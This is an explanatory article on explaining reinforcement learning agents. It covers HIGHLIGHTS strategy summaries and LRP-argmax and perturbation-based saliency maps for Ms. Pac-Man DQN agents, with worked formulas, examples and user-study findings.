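# Combining strategy summaries with saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents

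## What a strategy summary and a saliency map each tell the viewer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. People often find the resulting agents hard to understand, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining them. A strategy summary, which many papers call a policy summary, is a short set of clips or images of the agent acting in selected situations. A saliency map is a heat map over the screen that marks how much each region contributed to one decision. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined the two in one video and tested it on people who had to judge agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

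### An agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man

The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. A regular pill earns 10 points. A power pill earns 50 and briefly turns the ghosts blue. While they are blue, Ms. Pac-Man can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession. Cherries, which appear at random intervals and move through the maze, earn 100.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and the probabilities with which one state leads to another. In the set-up of Huber and colleagues, a state is a stack of the last four frames of the screen, each reduced to greyscale and to 84 by 84 pixels. The frames are stacked because a single one would not show which way a ghost is moving. The agent has nine actions: do nothing, the four directions and the four diagonals.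 It picks one and repeats it for four frames. In the basic version, its reward is the increase in the game score over those frames.

The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in every state. Its strategy is the pattern a person sees in that policy, such as "wait beside a power pill until the ghosts come close". Nobody wrote this pattern into the agent's code.

Between the state and the action stand the Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the standard definition, which in slightly simpler notation is:

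$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_{t+1}$ the reward that follows step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a 50-point power pill twenty steps away would add about 41 to the Q-value of moving towards it. The same number could also include up to 3,000 points, before discounting, for eating the ghosts that the pill makes edible.

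No table could hold a separate Q-value for every possible screen, so a neural network estimates them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) for this purpose. It takes the stacked frames as input and has one output for each action, so a single pass through the network yields the Q-values of all the actions at once. The trained agent then takes the action with the highest one. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which holds for the best possible policy:

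$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Training replays stored moves, compares the network's current estimate with this sum, and adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. Some training moves are random, so that the agent also tries actions that its current estimates rank low. Huber and colleagues trained their agents with a later version of this network, in which three convolutional layers pick out local patterns in an image and two fully connected layers turn those patterns into Q-values.

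### Why watching the agent is not enough

DQN chooses joystick actions directly from raw pixels, with no intermediate stage of human-designed features. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this kind of learning end-to-end. It made DQN a notable advance, but it also means that DQN has no ready list of concepts, such as "ghost" or "escape route", for anyone to inspect.

A viewer can watch the agent play, but cannot review every state it might meet. One Ms. Pac-Man state contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 grey values, and far more combinations of these can occur in play than a person could review. States that are not made up of pixels can raise the same difficulty. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions and readings from several kinds of sensor. Even an experienced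 driver will never have met or thought of many of these states, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Playing back long recordings does not help much either. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue that large parts of a recording may be uninteresting, such as an hour stuck in traffic, and that a viewer may give up or stop paying attention just before something important happens.

Rewards also arrive late. Mnih and colleagues point out that thousands of time steps can separate an action from the reward it leads to. When Ms. Pac-Man turns away from a row of pills, for example, she seems to be giving up points. A viewer who sees only that moment can't tell whether the turn is a mistake or the start of a ghost hunt that earns points several seconds later.

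### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across many situations, while a local explanation concerns one decision in one state. Amir and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would give the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient, whereas a global summary would show a range of patients in different conditions and the treatment the system would assign to each.

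The strategy summary is a global explanation. Amir and Amir define it as a set of trajectories $T = \langle t_1, \dots, t_k \rangle$ taken from recordings of the agent, where each trajectory is a run of $l$ consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. The budget $k$ limits the time and effort the viewer needs to review the summary. Each trajectory covers consecutive states because an isolated moment conveys little. One second of a car driving down a road, for example, could belong to almost any policy. Amir and Amir compare the summary to the highlight videos that sports scouts compile of a player's games. Scouts tend to leave out failures, but a summary of an agent should include them.

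The value of a strategy summary depends heavily on which moments it includes. Someone who has only seen a self-driving car on an empty highway knows very little about how it reacts when another car cuts into its lane. Huber and colleagues selected the moments with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that looks for states where the choice of action matters a great deal and avoids near-duplicates.

Saliency maps are local explanations. Computer vision researchers developed them to show which parts of a photograph most influenced an image classifier's label. A DQN also takes an image as input, so similar techniques can show which parts most influenced the Q-value of the chosen action. Huber and colleagues used LRP-argmax, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows only the strongest contributions back through the convolutional layers. A map that is bright around Ms. Pac-Man and the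 nearest ghost, and dark over a power pill in the far corner, indicates that the area around the ghost influenced the decision and that the pill hardly did. According to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), reinforcement learning researchers tend to read saliency maps over many frames as evidence about the agent's behaviour and internal representations, while image classification researchers usually use them to see which pixels mattered for one picture.

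Both methods are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a trained agent without changing it. Another local method, reward decomposition, splits a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward, so a viewer can see whether the agent expects reward from pills, power pills or ghosts.

All these explanations are meant to improve the viewer's mental model, a person's internal account of how the agent works and what it is trying to do. People form such models by watching a system behave, even without an explanation. Drawing on research into how people use computers, Amir and colleagues describe these models as incomplete and unstable, and add that people have trouble using them to predict what a system will do.

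### The case for combining the two

Amir and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a summary could include explanations of individual decisions. Huber and colleagues built their study on this idea, arguing that each method supplies what the other leaves out. A summary shows what the agent does in a range of situations, but not what information it used to choose its actions. A saliency map shows what information went into one choice, so viewers can't tell from it how the agent behaves elsewhere. After testing saliency maps for an image classifier on users, Alqaraawi and colleagues had concluded that explanations of single instances were not enough by themselves, which also supported adding global information to local explanations.

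A clip might show Ms. Pac-Man lingering next to a power pill as ghosts approach, but a viewer cannot tell from the clip alone whether the ghosts affect the agent's decision to stay. A saliency map over the same frames could show that the region around the ghosts contributed heavily to that decision. The map does not show what the agent does once the ghosts have turned blue, so the viewer needs another clip to see that.

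A strategy summary and a saliency map carry different information, but this does not guarantee that a viewer can absorb both at once from a moving video, or work out what the agent is using a bright patch on the screen for. Only a test with people can show whether viewers can do these things.

Although the two methods are complementary, a strategy summary can do without saliency maps, whereas every saliency map belongs to a state that someone has to choose. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier researchers typically generated maps for one trained agent in a few states, then inspected them by eye and interpreted the agent's strategy. Huber, Weitz and colleagues observe in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, the short conference version of the 2021 article, that studies of local explanations typically make this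 global decision about which states to show without acknowledging it.

The experiment has no group of participants who saw only local explanations, because any selection of states for that group would itself have given them global information. In other studies of saliency maps, when participants learn something from a few maps that a researcher chose, they may have learned part of it from the choice of states rather than from the maps themselves.

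### Three tests of what a viewer has understood

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers set people tasks that depend on having a good one.

The retrospection task comes closest to asking participants directly for their mental model of an agent, including what they believe its goal is. Participants watch the agent, describe its strategy in their own words and name the objects that matter to it. Huber and colleagues let them choose up to three objects from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. To score the answers, the researchers have to write a correct account of each agent's strategy themselves.

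In the agent comparison task, participants see summaries of two agents and choose the better one. Amir and Amir, and later Huber and colleagues, asked participants to choose which agent should play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing well. The task measures whether a person can judge an agent's ability. Huber and colleagues treat it as a measure of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. The right answer is easy to establish here because the agents' game scores can be compared. But a participant who guesses will be right half the time, and one who chooses correctly may have noticed only that one agent dies less often, without knowing how either agent plays.

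In an action prediction task, participants predict what the agent will do next, usually in a state they have not seen before. The task measures whether they can apply their mental model to a new case, and it stays close to the definition of a policy as a rule from states to actions. This makes it a natural test for the kind of summary studied in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), which aims to show the states from which a viewer can best reconstruct the policy. However, participants can predict an action correctly without much insight into the agent. For example, almost any competent Ms. Pac-Man player will keep running forward when a ghost is close behind in a corridor.

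## How a summary selects the moments to show

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects moments in which the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to its future reward. For example, the moment before a highway exit is important because a driver who misses the exit may face a long detour, while a choice between two city streets that reach the destination in about the same time is unimportant. The algorithm computes importance from the agent's Q-values, so nobody has to label the moments by hand.

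### The original algorithm

The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The score is close to zero when every move leads to roughly the same future reward, and high when one move leads to a power pill and another into a ghost. Saulières traces this notion of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. Before HIGHLIGHTS, researchers used it to decide when a teacher program should advise a student program.

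The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. The agent takes an action according to its trained policy. The algorithm adds the state and the action to a running list of the latest $l$ steps and drops the oldest.
2. It computes the importance of the current state.
3. It keeps the best $k$ states in a priority queue, a list from which the least important entry is always the first to go. While the queue has room, any state can enter. Once the queue is full, a new state enters only if it is more important than the least important entry, which it then replaces.
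4. The game continues for a fixed number of steps after a state enters. The algorithm then saves the running list as that state's clip, so the viewer sees what led up to the moment and what came of it.
5. No other state can enter until a minimum number of steps has passed. This gap prevents overlapping clips.

In the 2018 experiments, the algorithm selected five clips of 40 states each for each summary from 50 simulated games. Each clip showed an important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. The minimum gap was 50 states, so once a state entered the queue, the algorithm could not add any state from the next 50 steps, even a more important one. Amir and Amir nevertheless preferred to select during play because it takes less time and memory than working from stored games.

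### Avoiding near-duplicates

The most important states in a game may all look alike. Five clips of Ms. Pac-Man slipping past a ghost in the same corridor would fill the summary but show the viewer little more than one clip would. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV extension addresses this by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replacing that state if the new one is more important.

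Suppose, with invented scores, that a summary contains two ghost escapes with importance 90 and 80 and a cherry chase with importance 30. A third ghost escape has importance 70. Basic HIGHLIGHTS would drop the cherry chase to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the old escape it most resembles and discard the new one because it is less important. The cherry chase would stay, so the viewer would see two kinds of behaviour instead of one.

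### The 2018 user studies

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which they averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The agents were simpler than a DQN. They computed each Q-value as a weighted sum of seven game features and chose from at most four moves. Participants did the agent comparison task for every pair of agents with every type of summary, without seeing the score.

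The first experiment had 40 participants and two baselines. One baseline showed the first five clips of play, as if the viewer had watched the agent until time ran out. The other, which Huber and colleagues later called the likelihood-based summary, drew five clips at random from recorded play, so common states appeared most often. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds that a participant chose the better agent were about 12 times as high as with the first five clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The first five clips misled participants when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest. The strongest agent seemed to take more risks at the start, and participants often mentioned this when they explained their choice.

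A second experiment, with another 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, basic HIGHLIGHTS and random clips. Both algorithms beat random clips, with odds ratios of 5.2 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.1 for the basic version. Diversity made a significant difference for only one pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, where it raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught, or the stronger one eat ghosts. Part of the difference between the algorithms on this pair may come from an unusually poor result for basic HIGHLIGHTS, since participants in the first experiment had done better with it on the same pair. The difference was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data from both experiments.

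The 2021 article by Huber and colleagues contradicts itself about this result. Its text says that diversity helped most with the medium and high-quality agents, which it describes as the hardest comparison, but a figure caption gives the low and medium-quality agents. The 2018 paper shows that the caption is right. The low and medium agents were only 470 points apart, compared with 1,094 for the medium and high agents, and Amir and Amir found no significant benefit from diversity for the second pair.

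Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they were right. In the first experiment, they chose better between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary may think it sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

### Changes for the Atari agent

Several of the nine joystick actions in the 2021 study overlap because, as Septon and colleagues explain, the game converts each diagonal into a move in one of the four main directions. An agent can therefore learn to press "left" and hardly ever try "up-left". Huber and colleagues counted how often their three agents chose each action and found that two agents were clearly biased against some actions. An agent has little experience with the actions it neglects, so their Q-values may be arbitrarily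 low. Because the original formula subtracts the lowest Q-value, a neglected action can make an ordinary state look important.

Huber and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the best action and the runner-up:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The Q-values below are invented to show the difference and cover five actions instead of nine. At the open junction, all four directions are safe and the agent has never learned much about "up-left". In the ambush, ghosts are close and only "left" leads to safety.

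| State | Left | Right | Up | Down | Up-left | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open junction | 50 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Ambush | 50 | 25 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 30 | 25 |

The original formula ranks the junction first, entirely because of the neglected diagonal. The new one ranks the ambush first, as most viewers would.

The new formula also has a flaw: it can underrate an important moment when the two best moves have similar Q-values. If "right" were also a way out of the ambush, with a Q-value of 49, the importance of the ambush would fall from 25 to 1, even though every other move would still be a serious mistake. An agent that had learned to value "left" and "up-left" equally would cause the same problem whenever those were its two best moves. The formula works in Ms. Pac-Man because the agents tend to ignore the redundant actions.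 Septon and colleagues used it for Ms. Pac-Man but returned to highest minus lowest for a driving simulation with five distinct actions.

Other researchers use different criteria. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, count a state as critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a set threshold. By that measure the ambush scores 21.8 and the junction 10.2, and the ambush would still score 17 if it had a second way out. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the Q-values, which would put the junction first again, at about 304 to the ambush's 122. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares summaries built from several kinds of noteworthy moment, separately and together. The reconstruction approach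 of Lage and colleagues chooses the states as a set instead of scoring them one by one.

Huber and colleagues also selected the moments offline, from 10,000 recorded steps of play for each agent, because a deep network takes longer to choose each action and the saliency maps need further computation. The Atari game is deterministic, so they varied it by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start. The algorithm then ranks the recorded states and works down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary or in the surrounding clips.

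Huber and colleagues measured similarity as the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, over all the grey values of the input. To set how far a new state must be from the summary, they drew 1,000 random states from the recording, measured the distance between every pair, and took the distance below which the closest 3% of pairs fell. They chose 3% after inspecting a sample of states by eye and finding no obvious duplicates.

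They describe this procedure as equivalent to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but it relies on the threshold alone to keep the summary diverse. A state further down a ranked list can never be more important than one already chosen, so it could never replace that state under the original HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rule. The threshold is also based on a comparison of pixels, so the same kind of escape in two opposite corners of the maze counts as two different states. A ghost turning blue, however, changes only a small part of the image, even though it reverses what Ms. Pac-Man should do.

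The finished summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state, the ten states before it and the ten after. At four frames per state and 30 frames per second, a clip lasts just under three seconds. The likelihood-based summaries had the same format, but with states drawn at random from the recording. One random draw could be unusually good or bad, so Huber and colleagues made ten of these summaries and distributed them among the participants.

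### What the selection can miss

Both importance formulas depend on what the agent has learned. If an agent has never learned that ghosts can come out of a side tunnel, its Q-values for all moves stay nearly equal as a ghost approaches through the tunnel, so the state gets a low score. The summary then leaves out the moment that would best reveal the weakness, which a random clip could include by chance.

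Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. They offer this as one possible reason why participants in their first experiment clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the best-trained agent, whose Q-values were presumably more accurate. A state's importance also depends on the agent's skill. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielbera and Azaria, 2022) gives the example of a chance at a three-point shot in basketball, which matters less to a novice than to a professional because the novice will probably miss.

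Viewers may not notice when a summary leaves out a critical state. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people and the game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They put together sets of critical states by hand and told participants that these came from an agent. One set left out the situations in which the paddle must move up at once to reach the ball. Participants who saw this set did not report significantly less trust than those who saw a complete one, but trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent making a wrong move. People who saw sets with missing or superfluous states may have taken control from the agent more often, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong's simplicity may have made people more willing to assume that the agent could handle situations they hadn't seen.

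One remedy is to avoid relying on the agent's own judgement of importance. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) proposes learning from human observations which states are critical, to find situations where a system fails. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, but this would require putting the scores on a common scale. As *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out, many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the gaps between Q-values can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying every reward by ten would make every importance score ten times as large without changing what the agent does. The ranking of states for a single agent would stay the same, but the same score could mean quite different things for different agents.

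Separate summaries of two agents can also hide how they differ. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) note that two good agents may rank the same states as most important and act identically in them. Their summaries would then look alike even if the agents behaved differently in much of the rest of the game. Amitai and Amir's alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, runs both agents from the same states and shows the moments where their choices diverge and lead to very different outcomes. In their user study, participants identified the better agent more often with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS.

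A summary of important states also doesn't show how often those states occur. A Ms. Pac-Man agent might spend most of a game clearing pellets but look in the summary as if it constantly hunts ghosts. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, so that they do not give a single dramatic event too much or too little weight. Despite these limits, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has remained a standard point of comparison. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used it as the video benchmark for its written summaries.

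## How a saliency map is computed and laid over the video

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects the moments the viewer sees. To show what influenced the agent's decisions in those moments, a saliency map scores how much each grey value in the network's input contributed to one of the Q-values, usually that of the chosen action. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) describes such scores as a reduced form of explanation. A complete explanation would trace the whole chain of causes from input to output, which no method could do at the time.

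Researchers compute the scores in several ways, which measure different things and can produce different maps of the same decision. Saulières groups work on saliency maps for reinforcement learning by whether it uses gradients, perturbations or an attention mechanism, a component of the network that learns to weight parts of the image. A standard DQN has no attention mechanism, so its maps have to come from gradients, perturbations or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method used for the Ms. Pac-Man maps.

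### Gradients, patches and objects

A gradient map measures how much the Q-value would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter or darker:

$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Here $x_p$ is the grey value of pixel $p$ and $M_p$ is its score. The map is quick to compute because it takes only one backward pass through the network, but it can be coarse. Wang and colleagues made gradient maps for an agent playing the driving game Enduro. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) notes that these maps highlighted the area in front of the player's car but not the individual cars in it.

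A derivative also measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a ghost has already lowered the value of moving left as far as it can go, making the ghost slightly darker may not change that value. The gradient map would then not highlight the ghost, even if removing it would change the agent's decision.

Perturbation maps test larger changes. They cover or blur one region of the screen, run the network again and record the difference. In the simplest version, called occlusion, a small square of a single colour slides across the screen:

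$$M_p = Q(s,a) - Q(\tilde{s}_p,a)$$

where $\tilde{s}_p$ is the screen with the square over pixel $p$. Greydanus and colleagues adapted this idea to Atari agents in 2018 by blurring a circle around each pixel. They also compared the whole output of the network before and after, instead of the value of one action. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, give the resulting score for a DQN, which amounts to:

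$$M_p = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left(Q(s,a) - Q(\tilde{s}_p,a)\right)^2$$

Because this formula adds up the changes for all actions, a region can score highly without affecting the agent's choice. SARFA, the method that *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced, tries to avoid this. It converts the Q-values into probabilities and measures how far the perturbation lowers the probability of the chosen action, $\Delta P$. A second term, $K$, equals 1 if the other actions keep their relative probabilities and shrinks if they don't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

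$$M_p = \frac{2K\,\Delta P}{K + \Delta P}$$

The formulas can give very different results. Suppose an agent has Q-values of 50 for "left", 25 for "right", 24 for "up", 22 for "down" and 20 for "up-left". Covering a cherry lowers all five values by 15. Covering a power pill on the left lowers only the value for "left", by 30.

| Covered object | Best action afterwards | Occlusion | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
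|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Left | 15 | 562.5 | 0 |
| Power pill | Right | 30 | 450 | About 1 |

Greydanus and colleagues' formula ranks the cherry above the power pill, although only the pill affects where the agent goes. SARFA assigns the cherry no saliency. Occlusion ranks the pill first but still gives the cherry half the pill's score, because the cherry makes the whole situation more valuable.

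Perturbation methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work with any kind of agent, but each patch requires another run of the network. In the 2022 benchmark by Huber and colleagues, occlusion took about 11 seconds per map when it covered single pixels and 2.8 seconds when it covered two-by-two squares. The result also depends on what replaces the covered region. Ms. Pac-Man's maze has a black background, so a black square can erase a pill, whereas a grey square puts something new in its place.

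Iyer and colleagues (2018) removed whole objects instead of arbitrary patches. Their method finds the objects by template matching, which compares parts of the screen with stored pictures, and trains a new agent on this additional information. The score is the Q-value with the object minus the Q-value without it:

$$M_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{\text{without } o},a)$$

The sign makes this score more informative than a plain heat map. A power pill would usually have a positive score for moving towards it, and a dangerous ghost a negative one. However, someone has to supply the templates, and the method explains the newly trained agent rather than an existing one.

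### Passing relevance back through the network

LRP changes nothing on the screen. It runs the network once, starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards, dividing that value among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. A neuron's share is its relevance, $R$. Huber and colleagues set out two conditions that every version of LRP must meet:

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad\qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

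The message $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ passes down to neuron $j$ in the layer below. A neuron must pass on exactly as much as it received, and its own relevance is the sum of everything that reaches it from above. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j R_j^{\text{layer}} = \sum_p R_p^{\text{input}}$$

If the Q-value is 50, the scores of all the pixels add up to 50. This property, called conservation, doesn't determine how each neuron divides its share, and different versions of LRP use different rules for that.

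The z-plus rule divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions. An input's contribution is its activation $x_j$ multiplied by the weight $w_{jk}$ of its connection to the neuron:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{\max(0,\,w_{jk}x_j)}{\sum_i \max(0,\,w_{ik}x_i)}\,R_k$$

Take a neuron with a relevance of 10 and three inputs that contribute 4, 1 and −2. The positive contributions add up to 5, so the inputs receive four-fifths, one-fifth and nothing. The argmax rule gives everything to the strongest input:

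| Contribution | z-plus rule | Argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules conserve the 10 units, and both leave the third input out of the map, even though it lowered the neuron's activation from 5 to 3. Huber considers this an advantage in a video, where viewers have no time to compare evidence for and against a decision. It also means that the maps, unlike object maps, have no positive or negative sign, so a bright ghost could be prey or a threat.

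### Following only the strongest contribution

Huber, Schiller and André introduced the argmax rule in 2019, in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer Wise Relevance Propagation*, to make maps that people without a machine learning background could read. Huber cites a review by Miller, which found that people usually prefer explanations that select a few causes to ones that list them all. Other researchers had found that game-playing agents concentrate on certain objects, so a map with a few bright areas seemed a reasonable match for their behavior.

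LRP-argmax combines both rules:

1. It uses the z-plus rule from the Q-value back through the two fully connected layers. This spreads relevance over the output of the third convolutional layer.
2. It uses the argmax rule from the third convolutional layer to the second and from the second to the first, so each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most.
3. It returns to the z-plus rule for the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels.

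The last step uses the z-plus rule, which keeps the differences within the area that each neuron responds to. Colouring in the whole area would hide those differences, and using the argmax rule in this step too would highlight only a few scattered pixels.

Huber compares maps from the two rules in three Atari games. In a screen from Enduro, the z-plus rule marks the cars and the edge of the road, while LRP-argmax marks only the cars ahead. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, the z-plus map covers most of the aliens and all the obstacles. The LRP-argmax map concentrates on the aliens that the agent can hit. In Ms. Pac-Man, the z-plus rule highlights nearly every object, while LRP-argmax highlights the area around the player.

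These examples show that LRP-argmax is more selective, but not that it is more accurate. If the agent does take most of the maze into account, as the z-plus map suggests, the argmax map leaves out much of what influenced the decision. The argmax rule can also exaggerate small differences. If two inputs contribute 4 and 3.9, the z-plus rule would give them about 5.1 and 4.9 of the 10 units. The argmax rule would give them 10 and 0, and a slight change in the next frame could reverse that.

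A simpler way to get a sparse map is to keep only the highest scores of a z-plus map. Huber tried this with the top 42 values. In Space Invaders, the result looked much like the LRP-argmax map, but in Ms. Pac-Man the same cut-off removed the player's position. A cut-off also breaks conservation because it discards relevance, and it needs adjusting for each game.

### What happens when the network's weights are random

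A faithful map must at least depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks that test this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. If the map barely changes when a layer becomes random, the method makes little use of what that layer learned.

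Huber and colleagues applied these checks to LRP-argmax on 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states, using three measures of similarity between maps. The maps changed as more of the network became random, so they depend on the learned weights, but they changed too little when only the fully connected layers were random. One measure, structural similarity, remained fairly high, which Huber and colleagues attribute to the many zeros that all such sparse maps share.

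The weakness matters because the fully connected layers turn visual patterns into Q-values. In a standard DQN, the actions share every weight except those of the output layer, so a map that hardly responds to that layer will look much the same for every action. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that their maps don't discriminate between actions, and add that methods that do often have other drawbacks, such as producing noisy maps or leaving layers out of the analysis.

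The z-plus rule can produce identical saliency maps for actions with different Q-values. Suppose that three neurons contribute 4, 1 and −2 to the Q-value of "left", and 4, 1 and −4 to the Q-value of "right". The totals are 3 and 1, so the agent goes left. Only the third neuron's contribution differs between the two actions, but the rule gives that neuron no relevance for either one. It divides all the relevance between the other two neurons in a ratio of four to one for both actions, so the two maps are identical once scaled to the same brightness.

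A viewer who sees a bright patch around a ghost therefore can't conclude that the ghost is why Ms. Pac-Man turned left instead of right. The map indicates only that the area contributed to a Q-value, and the area might have contributed just as much to the Q-values of other actions.

### How well perturbation maps match the agent

Part of the difficulty comes from the Q-value itself, which combines an estimate of how good the situation is with an estimate of how much better or worse one action is than the others. A variant of DQN called a dueling network computes the two separately, and Huber extends LRP to it by dividing the relevance between them in proportion to their positive parts. If a Q-value of 50 consists of 40 for the situation and 10 for the action's advantage, four-fifths of the relevance explains why the situation is promising and one-fifth explains the choice of action. Huber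 coloured the two kinds of relevance red and green in his maps of Enduro, but the Ms. Pac-Man videos had only green.

The 2022 benchmark by Huber and colleagues tests the two estimates separately. It covers DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and five perturbation methods: occlusion, SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE and LIME. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output based on which patches are present.

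Most of the methods did well in the sanity checks. The main exception was the blurring method, whose maps depended little on the output layer. Using black circles instead of blur barely helped, but replacing the sum over all actions with the change for the chosen action helped a great deal, so the problem came from the formula rather than the blur. LIME's maps also stayed similar across versions of the network on one measure, probably because LIME uses the same hard-edged patches for every version.

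To test whether the maps matched the agents' decisions, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They measured the Q-value to check the maps against the agent's estimate of the situation, and the chosen action's advantage over the average action to check them against its estimate of the choice. They ran each test on 1,000 states per game, with both a black cover and a cover of random grey values.

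The average areas for Ms. Pac-Man include a comparison with maps made of random numbers:

| Map | Q-value, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
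| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random numbers | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the method and the test remove information in compatible ways. Black occlusion does very well when the test uses a black cover, but worse than random numbers when the test uses a random one. Grey occlusion shows the reverse pattern for the Q-value. The results also vary widely between states. Black occlusion's best score is 3.08, with a standard deviation of 3.2. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures.

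A map and a test may agree partly because they are similar. A map made with black squares shows what happens when parts of the screen turn black, and a test that starts from a black screen measures almost the same thing. The test also uses screens that would never occur in a game. Some agents gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the original.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can show in general which part of the screen was most relevant, and that each shows a narrower kind of relevance. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, and black occlusion shows which mattered to the estimated value of the situation. For example, other methods often marked the displayed game score as relevant, since it reflects how the game is going. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did so,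 and a player doesn't need the score to choose a direction.

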